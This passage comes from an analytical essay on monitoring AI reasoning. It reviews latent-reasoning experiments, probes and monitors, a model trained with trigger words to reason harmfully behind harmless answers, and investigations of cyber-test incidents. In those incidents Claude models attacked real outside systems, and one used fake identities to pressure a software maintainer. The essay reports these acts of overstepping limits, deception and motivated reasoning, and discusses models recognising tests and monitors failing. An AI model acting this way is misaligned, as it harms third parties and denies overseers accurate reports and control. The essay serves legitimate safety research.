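For the list 6, 9, 4, the results are 6, then 5 (the remainder when 6 × 9 + 1 = 55 is divided by 50), then 21 (5 × 4 + 1). Liang and Pan trained a three-layer model with CODI and found the intermediate results in its thoughts when there were two or three multiplications. With four or more, up to 31, they could reliably decode only the last one or two results. When they divided by a prime such as 41 instead of 50, even those disappeared, and the model's accuracy dropped sharply.

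Their explanation is that dividing by 50 lets the model discard information about earlier numbers. Multiplying by 10 always gives a remainder of 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40, so 50 possible earlier results collapse into five. Of the 49 possible multipliers, 29 lose information this way, so a model can often get the answer from the last few numbers in the list. When the divisor is prime, each multiplication only rearranges the possible results, so the whole list continues to matter, and the model couldn't keep track of it.

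When the steps vanish, the model may have found a shortcut, or it may be failing at the task. People worry more about a model that reasons competently through many steps nobody can decode, and Liang and Pan did not find one. But their result means that an inspector who decodes only the end of a long calculation can't assume the rest took place in the usual order. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) found that changing one continuous thought often affects a much later one more than it affects the next, while a written step mostly affects the one right after it.

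### Readable patterns without the mechanism

If a thought decodes to "30" when the solution needs a 30, the natural inference is that the model is multiplying 10 by 3 there. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of inference with a control model. They trained it on the same schedule as Coconut, but at each thinking position they gave it a fixed, learned token instead of feeding its own vectors back. The control therefore lacked the mechanism that is supposed to produce step-by-step thinking.

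The control showed the same patterns. On logic puzzles, its probability spread out and then narrowed, as Coconut's did. On arithmetic, its vectors matched the intermediate results more often than CODI's. Yet it relied on them less. Removing the thinking positions reduced its accuracy from 26.4% to 21.4%, while CODI's fell from 41.8% to 25.6% and Coconut's from 35.7% to 7.7%. One variant of Coconut was more accurate without its thoughts, rising from 30.8% to 39.1%. The readability of a model's thoughts is therefore a poor guide to how much the model relies on them, and Aswal and colleagues recommend treating continuous thoughts as "hidden computation, not hidden explanation".

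The criticism applies fully to the search for known solutions, which Dilgren and Wiegreffe call correlational evidence. It applies less to the problem about medals, where the decoded number changed with the question as the proposed step predicted. Even there, the model might compute 17 without using it to reach its answer. Dilgren and Wiegreffe cite an experiment on CODI that partly addresses this concern by swapping activations between runs, which confirmed that the model's answers depended on the intermediate results. The evidence that CODI works through recognisable steps is now fairly good for short arithmetic problems, but other kinds of problem would need their own evidence.

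### Detecting reliance on a hint

For many purposes, an inspector may need to know only one thing about a chain of reasoning, such as whether the model got its answer from somewhere it shouldn't have. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) asked how well a monitor can detect this with and without written reasoning.

The researchers gave a one-billion-parameter Llama model school arithmetic and multiple-choice questions about everyday life. Some prompts ended with a remark in which the user suggested an answer and asked for the model's opinion. The suggestion was always correct. A case counted as reliance on the hint only if the model gave the suggested answer with the remark and a different answer without it. Wrong suggestions would have made reliance too easy to detect, because a model seldom arrives at a particular wrong number by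 itself, so a monitor could have just checked whether the answer matched the suggestion.

The models needed extra training before they used hints consistently. The published CODI model's accuracy on arithmetic fell from 55.5% to 30.7% when it was given the right answer as a hint. After the training, every model scored above 90% with a hint, and accuracy without one was about the same as before.

Ferreira and colleagues then compared several monitors, none of which had access to what the model would have answered without the hint. The simplest flagged every answer that matched the hint. Another was Qwen3-14B, an off-the-shelf language model instructed to look for signs of reliance on the hint in written reasoning. A third was a language model trained on labelled examples of visible text, or of text decoded from continuous thoughts. The last was a probe on the activations at the answer.

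They scored the monitors by AUROC, the probability that a monitor rates a randomly chosen case of reliance as more suspicious than a randomly chosen case without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1. The table shows approximate averages for the two trained monitors. SIM-CoT is a version of CODI that trains each thought to match one written step.

| How the model reasons | Arithmetic: text | Arithmetic: activations | Everyday questions: text | Everyday questions: activations |
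|---|---|---|---|---|
| In writing | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| CODI, with thoughts decoded by the logit lens | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| SIM-CoT, decoded the same way | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| No reasoning, only an answer | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.94 |

Scores differ more between the tasks, and between text and activations, than between written and unwritten reasoning, as Ferreira and colleagues also conclude. On arithmetic, written reasoning revealed when a model had followed a hint, because the model often didn't adjust the reasoning to fit its answer. In one case the steps reached 80, but the model answered 60. The last step contradicted the answer in 79% of cases where the model relied on the hint and 4% of the others. On everyday questions, where a model can easily write something that supports whichever option it has picked, these figures were 26% and 7%. When the researchers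 replaced the reasoning in cases where the model relied on the hint with reasoning from a random other question, which forced a mismatch, the text monitor's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

However, while the monitors lost little on a new set of arithmetic problems, the probe's score on new everyday questions fell to 0.74 for CODI and to 0.53, close to guessing, for SIM-CoT. It scored 0.76 for written reasoning and 0.88 for the model that didn't reason. A company that trained a monitor on last month's jobs could see a similar drop when using it on this month's.

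The trained monitors also learned from labelled examples, which inspectors usually lack. The researchers had labelled these by running each question with and without the hint. Qwen3-14B had no such training and still reached about 0.88 on written arithmetic, though only 0.67 on everyday questions. It could not have been used this way on raw continuous thoughts.

### A harmful line of thought behind a harmless answer

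*Ulterior Motives* studied a more serious case than following a hint. Its Coconut model, again built on GPT-2, could reason harmfully while giving harmless answers. The model was trained to reason harmfully when one trigger word was present, and to answer harmfully only when a second was present too. With the first word alone, 91.7% of its answers were harmless, compared with 94.2% with neither word. With both, 87.6% were harmful.

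A probe was trained to distinguish thoughts that came before harmful answers from thoughts that came before harmless ones. It was then tested on telling apart two groups of cases in which nearly all the answers were harmless, but only one group contained the first trigger. Its accuracy fell steadily from 89.4% at the first thought to 58.3% at the sixth, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper interprets the decline as a sign that the model suppresses harmful planning before it answers, and recommends that monitors focus on early thoughts.

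A simpler explanation is that the probe detected leftover traces of the first trigger word. In both training and testing, every case the probe should have flagged contained that word, and no other case did. Such traces would also be expected to be strongest right after the prompt. Testing a second model, in which the same word had no effect on the reasoning, would have helped to separate the two explanations. The experiment does show that a model can give harmless answers while one word away from giving harmful ones, and that its hidden state early in its reasoning then differs measurably from that of the same model in its ordinary state.

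### What the small experiments leave open

Nearly all these results come from models with a billion weights or fewer, reasoning for six steps about a question that fits in a paragraph. The coding agent in our example makes 120 calls. The drop in verified chains for the Llama version of Coconut hints that larger models may be harder to read, but they may instead represent things more cleanly, and nobody has the data to tell which is true.

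Training also matters. Coconut and CODI learn from written solutions, so it isn't surprising that their thoughts resemble them. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that models that learn to reason in vectors from the start may be harder to interpret. They cite a study in which models trained from scratch searched several branches of the logic puzzles at once, while models adapted from ordinary ones did not.

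Their check by editing the prompt also depends on the task being arithmetic. Each step must be a known operation on numbers in the prompt, with a result that fits in one token. An agent might instead conclude "This test is obsolete" from a file name, a date and a half-remembered convention, and no formula predicts what the vector should decode to if someone changes the date.

Each successful detector was also built to find something its makers had specified beforehand. Someone reading written reasoning can notice reasons they hadn't thought to look for. If the agent had written that the release manager would be annoyed by another delay, the inspector would have noticed, although no one would have thought to train a probe for that. This ability is probably the largest loss when reasoning moves into hidden state. Natural language autoencoders might restore part of it, but they would also invent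 some details.

None of the experiments followed an aim over a long run. Reliance on a hint comes closest, but it lasts for only a single question.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

Until September 2026, these questions were about small models. That month the news site *The Information*, relying on an anonymous source with knowledge of the model's development, reported that OpenAI had built its new Astra model with recurrent depth, which would make it a looped model. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) summarises the report and the reaction. "Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in a form that people can't reliably understand. Looping appeals commercially because it gets more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model.

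The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Marcus (2026) argued in *Red Alert* that the technique might make monitoring difficult or impossible, only weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, which better monitoring might have prevented. Hashim explains that some critics objected to even a small step in this direction. They want a norm that no company gives up the ability to monitor a model in exchange for performance, and such a norm is easier to defend before someone breaks it.

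OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company cares deeply about monitoring written reasoning, and that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Depth means how much a model can compute in sequence before it has to write something down. A model that runs a block of 20 layers four times has a depth of 80, the same as an ordinary model with 80 separate layers. Pachocki is right to compare the models by depth, and by that measure a loop is no worse than a taller stack of layers. By comparison, a Coconut model with six continuous thoughts can pass through all its layers seven times before the next word.

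OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's architecture when it released the model, so outsiders can't convert "within a factor of two" into a number of layers. Equal depth also doesn't mean equal ability. A model from 2026 may do much more reasoning in 100 layers than one from 2023 did, just as a trained accountant can work out more than a novice in ten minutes without a notepad.

| Claim about Astra | Who stands behind it |
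|---|---|
| It has a looped design | An anonymous source; Pachocki did not deny it |
| Its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki, in public |
| Its written reasoning is less informative to a monitor than that of earlier models | OpenAI, in the document it published about the model's safety |
| Looping caused that decline | Nobody has shown this |

Even if the report is right, Astra differs from Coconut because a looped model still writes its reasoning in tokens, which an inspector can read in the log. But the decoding results for Coconut and CODI may not apply to looped models. Dilgren and Wiegreffe mention a study of a looped model in which logit lens readings became less meaningful as the number of passes increased.

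### Why written reasoning is getting harder to monitor

*Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes OpenAI as saying that in its standard tests, Astra's written reasoning revealed less about the model's misbehaviour than its predecessors' reasoning did about theirs. In March 2026, OpenAI had described models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor, and had treated deliberate concealment as a future risk.

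In November OpenAI published a broader study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), with Pachocki among its authors. It uses two proxies for how hard a model is to monitor. The first is how well the model can solve problems without writing anything down, because a model that can do more this way has less need to reveal its reasoning. The second is controllability, or how well the model can shape its written reasoning when it has a reason to. A model with good control could leave out whatever a monitor is looking for.

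Unwritten problem-solving improved with some architectural changes and with lower perplexity in the base model, meaning that it predicted the next token better. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase controllability. OpenAI rightly calls its measures of unwritten problem-solving and controllability imperfect, since a model that can hide its reasoning may never do so. But it concludes that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

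The finding about perplexity describes the problem that is hardest for developers to avoid. They can choose a different architecture or be careful about training data, but the first and largest stage of training exists to lower perplexity. If lower perplexity alone makes models better at reasoning without words, banning loops would only slow the loss of readable reasoning. The finding about architecture fits the story about Astra, though it doesn't confirm that Astra has a loop.

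*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, also reports that in pre-release tests, several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The LessWrong post predicts that within a year, monitoring written reasoning will very probably no longer serve the purpose OpenAI now uses it for. It adds that no promising substitute is in place. That forecast may be too pessimistic, but the small experiments with probes and decoders have not yet produced a substitute.

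### What the text would have told the inspector

The loss is easy to exaggerate, because written reasoning did not reliably reveal models' aims. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended that developers protect written reasoning, but also said that monitoring it is imperfect and misses some misbehaviour.

A model writes things down mainly when it needs them later. Working out which of 40 files causes a failure takes many steps, and the model has to keep the intermediate results somewhere. Preferring a clean report takes no steps, so an aim like that can influence every choice in a run without the model ever needing to write it down.

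The text may also justify a choice the model made for other reasons. In Ferreira and colleagues' everyday questions, most of the models' written reasoning was consistent with the suggested answer even when the suggestion had determined the model's choice. A trained monitor with the full text did only slightly better than guessing. Even a motive the model states openly may have little to do with its decision, as with the remarks about survival in the blackmail test.

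The inspector might lose little in the case of the deleted test. The agent would probably have called the test obsolete whatever its reason for deleting it, and the decision is short enough to make without writing out its reasoning. The inspector could lose more if the agent meant to delete tests for weeks without anyone noticing. The agent would have to find out who reviews its changes, keep its excuses consistent and remember which tests it had already removed. At present it would probably have to write some of that down, where an inspector could read it.

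## What investigations of real incidents found out about aims

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic discovered that its models had attacked outside companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Its investigators had the weights and the logs, including the models' written reasoning, so they could regenerate any hidden state they wanted to examine. They still took about six weeks to explain why the agents had acted as they did, and they changed their minds along the way. Meanwhile, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was investigating an attack on a real programmer by one of the same models. AISI could rerun the model and read its full reasoning, but knew little about its training.

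### Finding the runs

Anthropic first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which a model might have had internet access. The search found three incidents, which Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, but it missed a set of transcripts of tests that also involved internet access. Staff came across these transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, an organisation that was to review the incidents independently. The transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January.

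The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first filter for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but nothing else as serious.

This is reassuring about attacks that took place, but it reveals little about what the other agents would have done if they had come across a real company.

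In all four incidents, an outside partner had built the test. The model was wrongly told that it had no internet access and was asked to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. An unreleased research model broke into a stranger's system after its own target shut down. Claude Opus 4.7 took user data from a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon its task but couldn't because of a fault in the test, and it broke into a third party's machine.

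### What the agents said they believed

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. The agents apparently thought the real internet was part of the exercise, since some of them said so repeatedly in their reasoning. A LessWrong post, *claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals*, criticised this defence and called for better thinking about beliefs that a model may have reached through motivated reasoning. By September, Anthropic agreed that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. The simpler account persisted in the press, where *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) summarised the new assessment by saying that the environment had lied by accident "and the model believed it."

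The investigators changed their minds because of Mythos 5's log. In its written reasoning, the agent clearly treated a tool's result as a sign of the real internet only three times, or for about 1% of its actions. It described 72% of the results as part of a simulation and did not address whether the rest were real. The investigators then showed each result on its own to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. The model could evidently recognise the evidence, but it seldom did so during the task.

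That comparison probably exaggerates the bias. The agent had been told it had no internet access, which gave it a reason to doubt signs of a real network, while the fresh copies saw each result without that context. But over a run of more than 1,800 actions, an unbiased reader would surely have begun to doubt the instructions.

The investigators also paused the log at many points and asked the agent whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to its plan, it acknowledged this in up to 88% of its answers. By action 250, this had fallen to about 15%. It dropped to nearly zero after the harness first replaced the older text with a summary, then rose to about 40% after the second summary. The agent was on the real internet throughout, so these changes suggest that its answers depended heavily on what each summary included.

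The agent's other answers were also hard to trust. It acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time in ordinary questioning and 27% of the time when told that its answer was a private note its operators would not read. When it admitted some chance of harm and the investigators asked why it was continuing, it took back the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. Anthropic points out that some of these answers contradict each other, so they can't all be honest reports of what the agent believed.

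The written reasoning even made the attack harder to detect. Anthropic tested a language-model monitor on the log. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the agent's reasoning and about 50% when the investigators removed the reasoning. The agent's repeated statements that everything was simulated had led the monitor, too, to treat the attack as simulated.

### What would have stopped them

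Anthropic learned more about the agents' aims by restarting the runs with changes. Just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, the investigators added technical signs that the system was real. The share of reruns in which the agent wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of reruns with or without the signs. When the investigators instead added a line stating outright that the system was on the public internet, the agent never went ahead by the same route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

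An instruction could stop it too, if it was recent. The investigators inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope:

| Agent's turns between the reminder and the decision | Reruns in which it stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| One | 55% |
| Two | 45% |
| Three | 40% |
| No reminder at all | 0% |

Anthropic suspects that the agent's own recent activity outweighs earlier instructions. If so, the result of the branch test on our coding agent could depend on where the promise of review appears. A promise inserted at call 119 might stop most deletions, while the same promise in guidelines that the agent read at call 3 might stop very few. The inspector would need to try the promise at several points in the run before concluding how much the agent cared about review.

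Near the end of its log, the research model recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped attacking it. When the investigators restarted it from that point with new random draws, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. An exact replay with the original random seed would reproduce the decision every time, and an inspector might conclude that the agent reliably spares real companies. In reruns with a made-up company name, the agent never backed off. Beginning its reasoning with a statement that the systems were real made it back off every time.

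So the evidence that the company was real did influence the agent, but the good outcome in the log was mostly luck. It might still have stopped later. If each further stretch of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of ending the attack, the chance that it would stop within ten stretches would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.055)^{10} \approx 43\%.$$

Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent. If the agent tends to repeat its earlier decision, it could have gone on indefinitely.

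The investigators learned more about this agent's aim by adding an instruction that it could end the task without penalty if a fault had made the task impossible. In every rerun, it then gave up within four turns of its target shutting down. An agent that wanted to break into systems as an end in itself would have had no reason to give up.

For Opus 4.7, the text, the questions and the reruns mostly agree. Its reasoning called the website real. When asked, it said that the company was real 89% of the time and that it had permission 75% of the time. The reruns show which of these mattered:

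| Added to the log | Reruns in which it engaged with the real site |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing a business several years old | 67% |
| A notice on the site that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| A message from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Information about permission made a difference, but more proof that the company was real did not, because the agent already accepted that it was. It's less clear that the agent had believed it had permission, since it questioned its authorisation in only 1.5% of reruns. When the investigators asked who had authorised it, it always conceded that nobody had. It may never have considered permission until someone asked, in which case the 75% measures an answer it came up with only when asked.

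### The attack on a software maintainer

The second inquiry concerned runs from 25 to 28 July that became public on 4 August. UK AISI had given seven models a cybersecurity challenge over 122 runs, with internet access deliberately switched on. Its *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which was published in October alongside the institute's own study.

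In the worst run, Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project and created false identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the behavior "a severe form of dishonesty."

Because of an error in the test set-up, the prompt in some runs wrongly led the agent to believe that the challenge had no solution within its scope. UK AISI found that the agent also sometimes cheated when it had all the instructions it needed, so this belief cannot fully explain the cheating. There were too few runs to tell how much it contributed.

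Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested what the agent would have done with better information. They restarted it from a summary of its work, just before it submitted the malicious change. The original summary had described real people as "personas", so the agent was reading its own earlier conclusion. The researchers made the wording neutral and then added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. Another program simulated all the tool results so that nobody could be harmed. They ran 25 restarts at each of nine levels of clarification, and separately asked the agent about its situation.

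With about four clarifications about the victim, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in every restart. When the researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 restarts. They are right to find those three worrying, but the other 22 are just as informative about the agent's priorities, because they show that a single prohibition usually stopped the attack when 16 facts about the victim had not.

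This result conflicts with one of Anthropic's findings from the earlier incident, where one plain statement that a system was real stopped Mythos 5 from publishing the package. Here, a set of such statements failed to protect the maintainer. The placement of the statements may explain the difference. Anthropic put its statement in the latest tool result, while the institute put its clarifications in a long summary, and the experiment with reminders shows how quickly older text loses its effect. The agent had also gone further with its plan in the institute's experiment, and the institute counted preparations for an attack as continuing it. Moving the same clarifications from the summary to the latest tool result would test the first explanation.

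Järviniemi and colleagues also examined Mythos 5's arguments that the maintainer was simulated, and listed 15 kinds that they considered clearly invalid. In 90% of its answers, the agent pointed to a project file containing instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such a file. In 12%, it took the date, 2026, as a sign that the world was fake. The researchers call this motivated reasoning because every invalid argument supported continuing the attack, and because a lack of ability doesn't explain the arguments, since less capable Anthropic models made fewer of them.

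The one-sidedness of the agent's bad arguments is weaker evidence than it seems that the agent believed what was convenient. The maintainer was real, so there were sound arguments for "real", and bad arguments would tend to favour "simulated" anyway. A better test would reverse the incentive by giving the agent a task it could complete only by treating a simulated person as real. If its bad arguments then favoured "real", convenience would be the best explanation. If they still favoured "simulated", the agent might just have a habit of assuming simulations, perhaps because so much of its training took place in them.

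### What the activations added

Anthropic also looked for doubts that Mythos 5 had not written down. Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated in its reasoning at 234 actions. At 44 of those actions (19%), the natural language autoencoder's descriptions indicated that the environment was real. A second tool, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that precedes a given word. In sentences that called the environment simulated, signals for words such as "probably" and "perhaps" were raised at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in similar text.

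These readings are consistent with the private-note answers, but they don't establish that the agent knew the truth. A description that calls a web page real may reflect how the page looks rather than what the agent has concluded. The 19% would be easier to interpret alongside a figure for passages where an agent correctly called its environment simulated.

The autoencoder also consistently produced descriptions such as "building a justification for continuing" for 103 of 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 had called its actions harmless. Anthropic acknowledges that these descriptions could have an innocent explanation, since the agent was writing an argument for its view and would probably have carried on. Anthropic could make a fairer comparison with the research model. When asked whether it would proceed if it knew its target was real, this model often said no and then continued anyway. Signs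 of rationalisation appeared in 10 of 210 such answers, but Anthropic found no reliable sign of it in answers where the agent accepted that the target was real and stopped.

Anthropic regards its activation readings as weak evidence. It says it trusts written reasoning and answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them, but these methods gave contradictory answers about what Mythos 5 believed. The reruns gave the clearest results, though they also had flaws, such as simulated tool results and earlier text that already contained bad behaviour.

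No method settled whether Mythos 5 knew that it was attacking real systems. It may have talked itself into the convenient belief that they weren't real, which would explain why it acknowledged less harm as the run went on. It may have kept its doubts to itself, as the private notes faintly suggest. Or it may not have cared much, since signs that the systems were real affected what it wrote but not its actions. Anthropic found no evidence that the agent was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

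The two groups came closer to agreeing about the agent's aim. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and attributes the fault to biased reasoning and recklessness in pursuing it. Järviniemi and colleagues also think the agent's reasoning was biased towards finishing its task, though they say this is difficult to analyse. If an aim is defined as what an agent would do in situations outside the log, the reruns support the more specific claim that Mythos 5 would pursue its task in ways that harmed a stranger when the signs of harm were only suggestive, but would usually stop if someone had just plainly told it to.

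### Why newer models behaved better

AISI and Anthropic then tested other models in simulated versions of the incidents. AISI counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Anthropic's figures were higher partly because it counted any severely harmful action, including the use of a false identity.

| Model | AISI: tried to deliver malicious code | Anthropic: any severely harmful action |
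|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |

Mythos 5 did worst in both tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two bodies disagree about why Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, which came later, did better. Better training could have improved their behaviour, or they could have recognised that they were being tested.

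In September, Anthropic set out its evidence for the role of training. It had prepared exercises that set an impossible task and reward the model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with early forms of these exercises and one without, and released the second, partly because its staff found it more usable. It now calls this a mistake. In a later experiment, it took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and continued training it with a wider range of such exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, this copy averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model and 5.2 for their common starting point.

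Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't rule out that awareness of being tested explains the improvement. In only 2% of runs, Mythos 5 wrote while working on the task that it might be in a test of its alignment. The newer Anthropic models suspected this much more often, and models that suspect it generally don't attack.

A model that thinks the outside world is fake may be more willing to attack it, and in Anthropic's simulations every severely harmful run involved a belief that something was fake. Because that belief is correct in a simulation, the test may overstate how often the model would do harm in reality, whereas it may understate the danger if the model suspects an alignment test.

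A simple calculation shows how much awareness would have to explain. Suppose a newer model never attacks when it suspects an alignment test and otherwise attacks as often as Mythos 5, in 60% of runs. If it suspects a test in a share $s$ of runs, its overall rate is

$$0.60 \times (1 - s).$$

For suspicion alone to bring this down to Opus 5's 1%, the model would have to suspect a test in about 98% of runs. If it suspected one in only 70%, the rate would be 18%, and something else would have to explain the rest of the improvement. However, counting suspicions in the written reasoning gives only a lower limit, because it would miss any the model didn't write down.

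The two versions of Mythos 5 in Anthropic's training experiment could provide better evidence if someone measured how often each suspects a test, using activation readers as well as text. If the extra exercises improved behaviour without raising suspicion, the improvement would be due to the training. If suspicion rose too, the result would be ambiguous, because exercises built around impossible tasks might teach a model to recognise rigged situations and behave well only in those.

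Researchers could also directly reduce a newer model's suspicion that it is being tested, by pushing its hidden state away from that idea. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did something similar with Opus 4.6. If this made Mythos 5.1's attack rate climb towards 60%, and equally strong pushes in random directions had no such effect, awareness of being tested would be a good explanation for why the model almost never attacks. It would be a poor explanation if the attack rate stayed near zero.

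In one test that depended less on a convincing simulation, Anthropic gave newer models the real logs of the incidents up to a decisive moment and let them choose the next step. On the logs where Mythos 5 itself held back about 23% of the time, Mythos 5.1 did so about 85% of the time and Opus 5 always did. The tool results in these logs came from the real internet, so the models had no simulator mistakes to notice. This partly supports the training explanation, but the models could still have suspected a test, and they were continuing another model's work for a single turn. Opus 5 also almost never held back on the research model's log.

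A model can also behave better because it lacks the opportunity to misbehave. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in the institute's test, but the reasons in its reasoning text were mostly practical obstacles. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 mostly wrote that the attack was harmful or out of scope. The institute could check whether these were the models' real reasons by removing the obstacles and counting the attempts again.
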